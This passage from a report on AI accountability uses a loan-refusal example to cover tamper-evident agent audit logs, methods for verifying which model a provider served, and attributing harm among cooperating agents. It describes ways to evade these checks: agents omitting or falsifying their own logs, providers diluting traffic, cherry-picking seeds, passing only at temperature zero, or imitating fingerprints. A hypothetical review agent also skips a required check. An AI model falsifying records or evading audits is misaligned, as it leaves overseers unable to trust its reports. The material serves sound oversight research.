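Rules about which entries must appear together make some omissions visible. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a log for high-risk systems could require an approval before every completed deployment, so that a missing approval would stand out. Sharif applies the idea to single actions. Before a high-risk agent changes a database or sends a message, he requires a record of the authorisation, and afterwards a second record of the result. He argues that a log written only afterwards cannot show that any check took place first. But the recorder itself labels a record as written beforehand. To test that label,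 an auditor would need to compare an independent time-stamp on the record with the time of the account update from the lender's database.

Who writes the log matters as much as the timing. An agent that writes its own log can leave things out or falsify them. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) therefore separates the store from the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own records may be useful to its operator but cannot by themselves bind it before a third party. Hood (2026) has the log's operator sign the entries with a key the agent doesn't control. Another draft, circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, gives the records to an independent custodian, who checks that the sequence has no gaps.

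Sharif recommends a separate recorder for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, and argues that this removes any incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true when the agent is under suspicion, but a lender that runs the recorder and is itself under suspicion still has that incentive. He also suggests keeping two copies, which deals with this problem better. The lender keeps a searchable copy, an outside auditor keeps one that accepts only additions, and they compare the two every hour or every day.

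Other companies' logs can reveal what the lender's log omits. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user, the agent and each outside service record their own part under a shared identifier. In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Her own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's may be at fault, and comparing their records could show which. In the loan case, the credit agency's record of a request would reveal a lookup missing from the lender's log. Where companies won't share their logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each publish a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few harmless details such as the model version, so that an auditor can confirm the link without reading the rest.

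### The search for a common format

There is no agreed standard for these records yet. Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless it is replaced. He revised it on 19 August 2026, and that version expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF listed the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission that no IETF group had adopted.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked for a meeting to set up an IETF working group that would have defined common audit records for agents. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz issued a new version of their architecture in September, again as individuals. Meanwhile, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed another record format.

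Sharif's format requires the version of the agent software, but the name of the language model is optional, and the temperature and seed have no named fields. Developers can add them, but a log could follow the format exactly and still omit much of what an investigator needs to understand why two runs differed.

### Storage, privacy and erasure

Entries made up mostly of hashes take little space. Sharif estimates that 10,000 records a day take up 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression, and that hashing and signing add about two milliseconds to each record. Outside time-stamps take far longer, at 50 to 200 milliseconds each, so he advises requesting them in batches. These are his own figures, and no outside test supports them.

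Under his rules, one loan application would produce about nine records: the start and end of the session, the request for the credit file and its result, the decision, and two each for the account update and the letter. His 10,000 records would therefore cover about 1,100 applications. The full texts take more room. If the lender kept 500 kilobytes of prompts, files and responses for each application, 1,100 applications a day would fill about 200 gigabytes a year. Most lenders can afford to store that much, but reading it may be harder. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to generate millions of records, which auditors could use only with software that summarises them and picks out anomalies.

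A log that holds everything about every applicant also creates a privacy risk. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata rather than text where possible and recording who looks at the log. Sharif goes further and allows only hashes of inputs and outputs in the trail, not the raw text. The applicant then depends on the separate store, because nobody can read a refusal from its hash. If the lender deletes the text, the hash can only verify a copy that someone else kept.

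The conflict is sharpest over erasure. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, but a tamper-evident log is designed to reveal any erasure. The right has exceptions, including for data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. A lender could therefore often refuse to erase a log entry while it has a duty to keep it, but the conflict returns once that duty ends.

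Sharif's answer is for the lender to destroy the record's content and replace it with a tombstone, a short notice that gives the reason for the deletion and the original record's hash. The checking program compares that hash with the one in the next entry and accepts the break in the chain if they match. This keeps the deletion visible, but a dishonest lender could still use a tombstone to make the removal of an awkward record look legitimate. The lender could also change the stated reason later without being detected, because the next entry's hash covers the original record and not the tombstone. Logging each deletion with its reason as a new entry would make such a change detectable.

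Keeping personal data out of the log from the start is simpler. The lender stores the data elsewhere, logs only a hash and deletes the data when the time comes, which leaves the chain intact. Sharif maintains that nobody can recover the original from the hash. That is a fair assumption for a long, unpredictable text, but a short item is easy to guess. A century contains about 36,500 dates, so anyone with the hash of a date of birth can try them all almost instantly. To prevent this, the lender can add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and later delete the number with the data. Cryptography doesn't settle whether the remaining hash still legally counts as personal data. Sharif tells organisations to include hashed data when they respond to erasure requests.

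### Logging duties under the AI Act

In the European Union, the lender will eventually have to keep logs by law. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

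These duties don't apply yet. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for uses such as credit scoring, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Sharif's August draft still gives the old date and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26(6), so a developer shouldn't rely on its compliance table.

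The phrase "under their control" matters when the model runs on another company's servers. The lender controls its own log of prompts and responses, but only the model's provider knows what happened inside the service. If the lender built its own agent around a general-purpose model, the Act may treat the lender as the provider of the high-risk system. The model company's internal logs could then fall outside both retention duties, and the lender would have to negotiate access to them in its contract.

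Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or seeds either. An ordinary log that the lender can edit might satisfy its wording, although technical standards could require more. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If the applicant learns only a year later that the agent treated her unfairly, a lender that kept its logs only for the minimum period may no longer have them.

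## Verifying which system produced an output

The lender's log entry for the refusal lists credit-model-4.2 at a temperature of 0.7. The signature and hash chain can expose later changes to the entry, but the entry would look the same if a different model had produced the refusal. The lender may not know which model ran, since it only sends a prompt to the provider's server and receives text back.

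Providers can save money by serving a smaller model than the one advertised, or a quantised version, whose weights have been rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Faults can also change what a customer gets. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at the AI company Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and kept a model from choosing its most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. *DiFR* also cites tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some companies serving that model scored only 61–72% for similarity to a reference version in how the model used tools.

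To check a provider, a verifier such as the lender's auditor compares the output with a specification of the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and any seed. The methods differ in what the verifier needs and what can be concluded if the output passes.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What a pass shows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The weights, the seed, and matching hardware and software | The specification produces exactly this text | Slower serving, plus the rerun |
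| Replay with a shared seed | The weights, the seed and the sampling method | A batch of texts fits the specification, allowing for rounding | One fast pass through the model |
| Activation fingerprints | The weights, and data the provider saved during the run | The specified model gives these internal values for this text | Usually a few bytes per token or less, plus one pass |
| Black-box tests | Many answers from the service and from a trusted reference | The service's answers resemble the reference's | Often less than a dollar |
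| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and a public fingerprint of the weights | The model with that fingerprint computed this output | Minutes or more of computing for one pass |
| Hardware attestation | A statement signed by the processor | Approved software ran on a genuine processor | Special hardware, and trust in its maker |

### Exact replay

If a server always gives the same output for the same input, an auditor can rerun a loan decision and compare the two texts byte by byte. Batch-independent kernels make this possible, but they can slow down a busy server. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran eleven requests at once and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the software put the whole batch through the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens a second, which delayed the other ten requests even though they didn't need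 repeatable answers.

LLM-42 avoids most of this overhead because rounding rarely changes a token. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but shared little after the first difference. LLM-42 therefore lets the server generate text normally and checks it in short stretches, typically of 32 to 64 tokens. It recomputes each stretch in a batch of fixed size, so the additions happen in the same order every time. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If not, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

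More than half of the requests finished without going back. Only requests that need repeatable output incur the overhead. The lender could request repeatable output when the agent decides on a loan, but not when it words the letter. An auditor would still need the same software and, judging by Suzuki's results, the same type of processor.

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's service, which adds a procedure for disputes. Each request fixes the software package, the type of processor, the driver version, the decoding settings and the seed. The operator that runs the model signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes it with encrypted copies of the request and output. For a limited period, anyone can challenge the result. A committee of verifiers then reruns the request and votes on whether the new output matches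 the original byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds vote that it matches, the operator loses money it deposited, and the committee's majority output replaces the original. Verifiers decrypt the request only inside protected hardware, so a challenge need not expose the applicant's data.

The design assumes that verifiers holding at least two-thirds of the deposited money are honest. For a lender, the time limit on challenges is a bigger problem than this assumption. A short challenge period suits an automated trade, but a loan applicant may not suspect anything until months after the refusal.

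Replay doesn't have to cover the whole text. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, generated a 792-token answer in 32.13 seconds. Regenerating only the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth of the time. They propose that several verifiers each check a few randomly chosen segments. If an answer has k segments, someone has altered f of them, and q verifiers each check r, the chance that at least one verifier finds an alteration is

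P = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r segments from k. With 20 segments, two of them altered, one verifier checking two segments has a 19.5% chance of finding an alteration. Ten such verifiers have an 88.5% chance.

### Replay with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a check that works when the hardware differs. Their method, Token-DiFR (for "token divergence from reference"), allows for small rounding differences and looks for larger ones.

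1. The provider generates text with the specified model, settings and seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished text into a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the scores, or logits, for every possible token at every position.
3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the random numbers at each position and works out which token its own copy would have chosen.
4. If the provider's token is different, the verifier measures how far it fell short of the expected one.
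5. The verifier averages these measurements over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

At every position, the verifier's copy takes the provider's earlier tokens as input rather than its own, so a rounding difference that changes one token doesn't affect the comparison at later positions. The single pass is also quick because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, models often process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate new text.

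The random choice in step 3 uses a method called Gumbel-Max. The toy customer-service agent described earlier chose its action by drawing one number between 0 and 1. Gumbel-Max instead draws a separate random number for each token, adds it to that token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ, with gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula for the noise gᵢ ensures that each token is chosen with exactly the probability the earlier temperature formula gives it. Once the seed fixes the noise, only differences in the logits can change which token is chosen.

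The Token-DiFR score for a claimed token c is the highest total minus the claimed token's total:

δ = maxᵢ zᵢ − z_c

Suppose there are three possible tokens and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The verifier's copy picks B. If the provider claims A, the score is 0.1, which slightly different rounding could explain. If the provider claims C, the score is 4.6, which is very hard to explain by rounding.

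Without the seed, the verifier knows only that the model outputs A about 54% of the time, B 45% and C 1%. An honest provider would produce C about once in a hundred draws, so a single C would prove little. With the seed, the verifier knows that this draw should have produced B.

Some sampling settings allow only the most likely tokens. If the provider claims that the model produced an excluded token, that token's score would be infinite, so the verifier caps very high scores to keep a few rare tokens from dominating the average.

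To choose the threshold, the verifier runs the specified system on trusted machines and records the scores that rounding produces in honest runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the average score in every honest set-up rounded to 0.00. It was 0.04 when the researchers quantised the model to 4 bits per weight and 0.51 when they used the wrong seed. A threshold between the honest and quantised averages can distinguish the quantised model from the honest set-ups if the verifier averages over enough tokens.

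Whoever calibrates the test must also decide which differences to accept. With a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used software library produced differences about as large as those from a form of quantisation the researchers wanted to detect. They left that library out of their main honest baseline. A lender's auditor would have to make a similar choice, and the lender and provider may disagree about it.

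### How well Token-DiFR detects changes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts, generating up to 512 tokens for each. Some runs followed the specification but used different processors or software. Others broke it in one respect, for example by quantising the model, using the wrong seed or raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

According to the paper's summary, the provider's and verifier's tokens matched more than 98% of the time in honest runs, but its detailed results for Qwen3-30B-A3B include honest set-ups with match rates of 97% and 95%. Matching tokens alone are weak evidence, because most tokens are so likely that almost any version of the model would choose them. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% of tokens matched, depending on the model.

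The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch from a faulty system scores higher than one from an honest system. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. "8-bit cache" means the server rounded the intermediate results it stores while generating text.

| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
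|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. An auditor who wants few false accusations needs more tokens. When the researchers considered only thresholds that wrongly flagged less than 1% of honest batches, the AUC over that range was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000.

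The small temperature change was much harder to detect, because honest runs on Nvidia's A100 and H200 processors already differed from each other. When the verifier used the same processor type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes. At that size, the test can show whether a month of loan decisions fits the specification, but not whether one applicant's refusal does. If the provider had used a cheaper model only for her application, the difference could easily be lost in the batch average.

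A simpler test needs no seed and measures only how likely the specified model was to choose each of the provider's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by lowering the temperature of a quantised model until its average score matched that of the specified model. Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model, because the individual tokens no longer fitted the seed.

Token-DiFR doesn't prevent the hidden reruns described earlier. If the lender chooses the seed, it can keep trying seeds until it gets a denial, and that run will pass because the specified system does produce a denial with that seed. With the toy agent's 1.9% denial rate, this would take about 53 attempts on average. An outsider could set the seed instead, or the provider could use the accountable randomness that Backes and colleagues designed.

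The verifier doesn't need a seed at temperature 0, so Karvonen and colleagues used that setting in November 2025 to test five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. Two companies, Groq and SiliconFlow, had scores consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three companies' scores diverged more, but two of those companies used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by serving the right model only when the temperature is 0.

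### Activation fingerprints

Even when two versions of a model produce the same token, their activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to its logits, usually differ slightly. A provider can save a compressed sample of these numbers, and a verifier can later run the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compare its activations with the sample.

TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, saves the 128 largest activations from the model's final hidden layer, along with their positions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantisation. Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, uses a random projection to compress the thousands of activations at each token position into a few numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights that the provider and verifier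 generate from a shared seed. The score is the distance ‖Pa − Pâ‖, where P is the table of weights, a is the provider's list of activations and â is the verifier's. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so similar activations produce a low score.

Activation-DiFR needed two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999, while Token-DiFR needed 300. Detecting the 8-bit cache took up to 16 tokens. An auditor could therefore check a single loan decision. On matched hardware, Activation-DiFR needed less than half a byte of data per token for Llama 3.1 8B. In the hardest test, which used different processors, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

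The provider has to save the fingerprint during the original run. If it didn't do so on the day of the refusal, nobody can recover it afterwards. An ordinary hash of the activations wouldn't work as a substitute, because small rounding differences between runs would change the hash.

Activation fingerprints also don't check how the tokens were chosen. A provider could write a refusal by hand, pass it through the specified model and save the activations, and the fingerprint would match. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a provider trying to save money would gain nothing, since it would still have to run the correct model. But by their figures, processing finished text is cheaper than generating it, so the provider may still save some money. And someone who wants a particular applicant refused may not care about the cost. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the fingerprints with Token-DiFR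 when the stakes are high.

### Testing a service from outside

An outsider can also test a service by comparing its answers with those of a trusted reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to both, collected several answers to each and compared them position by position. If both samples come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the two samples as within each one. Their statistic is

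average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose two answers from the same sample share 12 tokens on average and two from different samples share 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To see whether 6 is unusually large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the samples and recalculates. If shuffling almost never produces a value that high, the two systems probably differ.

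In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantisation and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantisation.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, covering four of Meta's Llama models served by nine companies. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta published. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Each test cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have, but the test could not distinguish between quantisation, a bug and deliberate substitution as the cause.

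In July 2026, Bruckner ran a larger survey for *One Token Is Enough* (2026), testing 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. He used requests with one-word answers, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased in its own way. Asked in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The full survey cost $34.44. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the method rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors.

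Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. In 10 pairs, the answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. He overstates this result by describing it as a greater difference than two distinct models typically show. One of his examples, GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service, had a distance of 0.392, below the median of 0.463 for different models. He also acknowledges innocent explanations, including updates and quantisation that the developer allows. His figure can't be used to judge whether providers have improved since 2024, because he compared providers with one another, while Gao and colleagues compared them with Meta's weights.

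*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that an unofficial reseller advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but the answers it returned matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

A dishonest provider can try to evade these tests by switching models for only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If one request in fifty goes to a cheaper model, most test questions will still reach the advertised one. Newer methods such as *KBF* (2026) therefore include tests with mixed traffic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

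Even an accurate black-box test describes the service only at the time of the test. An auditor who runs one in December learns little about which model refused a loan in October, unless the lender kept enough of October's outputs for comparison.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the private data involved. A provider would first publish a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. For each output, it could then prove that the committed weights produced that output from the given prompt. The verifier would not need to see the weights or trust the provider's machines.

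These proofs take a long time to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 44 minutes per token for Llama 2 7B. An earlier system, zkLLM (2024), took 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B. TOPLOC's developers multiplied zkLLM's figures by 2,000 tokens to estimate about 23 days for the commitments and 18 for the proofs. Those estimates may be too high, because one pass over a finished text covers every position, and the provider could probably reuse the commitment to its weights. Even so, proving one pass took over 13 minutes, and both models are small by current standards.

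Progress in 2026 has come partly from reducing how much the provider has to prove. Alves and colleagues, who sell an alternative, say that proving a full pass through a large model still takes minutes to hours. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines verifiable computation, the wider family of methods that includes these proofs, with random audits, so that the provider doesn't have to prove every answer. One of its experiments replaces the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the 8-billion-parameter version.

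Random audits need few checks to catch a provider that cheats often. If it cheats on 10% of requests, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it cheats on 1%, the same chance takes 299 checks. The applicant benefits from the deterrent, but she gets no proof about her own refusal unless the audit happens to select it or the provider can still produce a proof later.

Hardware attestation is currently more practical. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved software's hash. If the protected program also signs its output, the auditor can link the refusal to the software that produced it.

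Attestation works even when outputs vary, because it doesn't require a rerun. The hash has to cover not only the program but also the weights and settings, or the provider could change the weights and settings undetected. The auditor must also trust the manufacturer and the security of the protected area. The threats that Alves and colleagues list for their own system include attackers who extract secrets by observing the hardware from outside.

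### Conformity and correct decisions

All these methods compare an output, or the process behind it, with a specification, but they don't test whether the specification is any good. If the lender declares a model that discriminates against women, and the provider runs it faithfully, the refusal passes. It also passes if the credit file contained somebody else's debts, because the verifier feeds the same wrong file into its own copy of the model. Chong and colleagues similarly note that their method cannot prevent a model from making false statements, but can trace them to a particular model and prompt.

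A failed check doesn't show that the decision was wrong. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, 92–93% of the tokens from 4-bit models were the ones the full model would have chosen, so a quantised model and the full model might well have refused the same applicant. Finding out whether the substitution caused the refusal takes other methods, such as replay with one action removed.

The specification also usually covers only the model. Verifying the model's output doesn't show that the letter repeated it accurately, so the auditor still needs the provenance record and the audit trail for the agent's other steps.

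### Closed models

Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning the developer doesn't publish the weights. Outsiders can't use exact replay, Token-DiFR or activation fingerprints on these models, because all three require a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that a closed provider could still use their methods to monitor its own service, but the public would have to trust the results it reported.

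Black-box tests still work for checking resellers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses the developer's official service as the reference for most of the models it covers, so a lender that buys a closed model through a reseller could check whether it gets the same model. The official service has no outside reference, so a customer can compare it only with the service's earlier answers, and a change may be an update. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, because he couldn't observe their direct one-word answers.

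Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation are the most promising options for closed models because they can keep the weights secret. But the provider would have to adopt them, and someone independent would have to confirm that the committed weights belong to the model that regulators or auditors examined. Without that check, the proof would show only that the provider ran some fixed but unknown model.

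The refusal the loan applicant received came from a hosted model that offered no seed. If the model is closed and the provider saved neither a proof nor an attestation, no outsider can verify which model produced the refusal. The auditor would have to rely on the provider's records, perhaps with a signed response that names the version.

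## Attributing a harm to those who caused it

Even if an auditor could confirm which model refused the loan and had the lender's complete log, she would still have to work out whose error caused the refusal. A log lists events in order, but it doesn't show which ones affected the outcome.

Attributing a harm is hardest when several agents share the work. Suppose the lender replaces its single agent with a team. An income agent, a debt agent and a fraud agent each look for a reason to refuse an application and send any objection to a decision agent, which refuses if it receives even one. A review agent must check every refusal before the letter goes out.

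Two errors may each be enough to cause the refusal. The income agent misreads a payslip and objects that the applicant earns too little, while the debt agent mixes her up with another customer and objects that she owes too much. If the auditor removes either objection and reruns the decision, the other still leads to a refusal, so testing them one at a time would clear both agents. Hu and colleagues' contribution measure κ would be zero for each agent for the same reason.

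An error may also have no effect. The fraud agent objects without the evidence its rules require, but the objection arrives after a deadline and the software discards it. The debt agent's mix-up alone causes the refusal. In the log, however, the fraud objection appears just before the refusal, so it looks like an obvious cause.

The fault may also be a missed check. This time the credit agency's file itself contains another person's debts, and the debt agent reports them accurately. The lender's rules require the review agent to compare the date of birth in the file with the one on the application, which would have exposed the mistake. The review agent skips this comparison, and a log of events doesn't record omissions.

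### Asking a language model to find the culprit

The easiest approach is to give the log to a language model, called a judge, and ask it who was at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each log, human experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. The three experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15–30% of them.

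The main judge, GPT-4o, either read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5% of the time), and the right step most often when it went step by step (only 14.2%). All three methods got worse as the logs got longer, and on logs of more than about 90 steps they almost never found the right step.

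Later results are better, partly because the models have improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simple methods with a newer model, GLM-5.2, then used the same model in a more elaborate procedure. In that procedure, software maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and then asks the model to choose the decisive error.

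Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead gave the judge more information. The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not what it received, and they concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures from such logs. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with full records. Adding the agents' inputs and the system's configuration raised the share of failures for which the judge identified the correct step from 17% to 30%. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspected steps raised it to 33%.

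| Benchmark and method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best simple judges, Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, best simple judges with GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues | 62.5% | 31.5% |
| Who&When, dependency map with GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, full records, Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns, Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
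| Who&When Pro sample, dependency map with GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row needs caution. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, which its developers made by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This gives the labels a firmer basis, but an inserted error can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program to pick out the faulty step from the words in each step's reasoning, without comparing steps. It found 95–100% of the errors in two of the benchmark's systems, while GPT-4.1 found 59% in one of the two. Xu and Gao also moved one trace to test judges that had not trained on the benchmark's labels, and those judges made little use of it. The 80.3% may therefore reflect real tracing of causes, but the score alone can't establish that.

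The benchmarks also differ on the right answer. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, assigned to check facts, misses it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. Both benchmarks require a single culprit, although *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites researchers who argue that labelling a single step often makes no sense. When either of two errors would have been enough to cause the refusal, a judge that must name only one can't answer completely.

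### Messages that name their causes

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) proposed a method that can identify several causes or none. It combines a tamper-evident record with a calculation of how much each message mattered. They designed it mainly for teams of robots controlled by AI systems, but the same steps apply to the lender's agents.

Every message in Audita includes its author, its content, references to the earlier messages it acts on, the effect its author intends, and the author's digital signature. The debt agent's objection would refer to the message that delivered the credit file and list reaching the decision agent as its intended effect. The system rejects a command without such references, and recipients acknowledge each delivery, so a message that later disappears leaves a visible gap. A recorder seals the messages in batches with Merkle trees. The lender's log entry for the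 refusal has no field for causes or intended effects, so the lender would have to change its logging to use this method.

An investigator first defines the harm as a condition that can be checked against the record, such as a refusal on the applicant's account. The software follows references back from the harm and collects the messages that led to it. It then checks whether each message's intended effect happened and contributed to the harm. The fraud agent's discarded objection fails this test, so the software excludes it regardless of its content.

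### Degrees of causal responsibility

The remaining messages each get a grade between 0 and 1, based on what would have happened without them:

grade = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a set of messages, or of required actions that nobody took, such that changing all of them would have prevented the harm. It must have no unnecessary members. W is a set of other facts that the investigator keeps as they actually were while changing X. |X| and |W| are the sizes of the two sets. An agent's overall grade is the highest it gets from any such pair.

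For the refusal with two sufficient errors, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Remove the income agent's objection. The debt agent's objection remains, so the refusal stands.
2. Remove only the debt agent's objection. The income agent's objection remains, so the refusal stands again.
3. Remove both. The decision agent has no objection and approves the loan.

X therefore contains both objections. The investigator doesn't have to hold anything else fixed, so W is empty and each agent's grade is 1 / (2 + 0) = 1/2.

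W matters when removing one cause would trigger a substitute. Suppose the debt agent's objection is the only one, but without it the software would have called a backup agent, which would have refused the loan for a bad reason of its own. If the investigator removes only the objection, the loan is still refused, but it is approved if the investigator also holds fixed the fact that the backup agent never ran. X and W then have one member each, so the debt agent's grade is 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2.

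Chockler and Halpern introduced such degrees in *Responsibility and Blame*, observing that each voter is less responsible for an 11–0 election victory than for a 6–5 one. Six voters must change sides to overturn the 11–0 result, so the formula gives each of the eleven a responsibility of 1/6. Only one must change sides to overturn the 6–5 result, so each of the six winning voters gets 1.

As the 6–5 vote shows, the grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. They can also look odd on their own. In the two-error case, the decision agent followed its rules exactly but gets a grade of 1, because the refusal would not exist without its message, while the agents that made the errors each get only 1/2. Audita therefore uses the label "conduit" for an agent that faithfully passed on what it received, and separately checks whether each agent broke a rule.

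Lawyers already use a related test, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compared it with the theory behind these grades. Du and Chen prove that the two approaches identify the same causes, and that W is always empty, in incidents where an extra faulty message or missed duty can never make the harm less likely. All their simulated incidents are of this kind, so their tests provide little evidence about cases like the backup agent.

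### Replay with the suspected cause removed

The grades rest on a model of what would have happened, so Audita doesn't report a cause until a rerun has confirmed it. It replays the events with X changed and W held fixed, and checks whether the risk of the harm falls by at least an agreed margin, δ. If it doesn't, Audita drops the claim.

When the investigator can fix the model weights, software versions and seeds, one replay gives a definite answer. Du and Chen ran replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server because, they report, simultaneous requests can alter rounding even in serving modes meant to prevent this.

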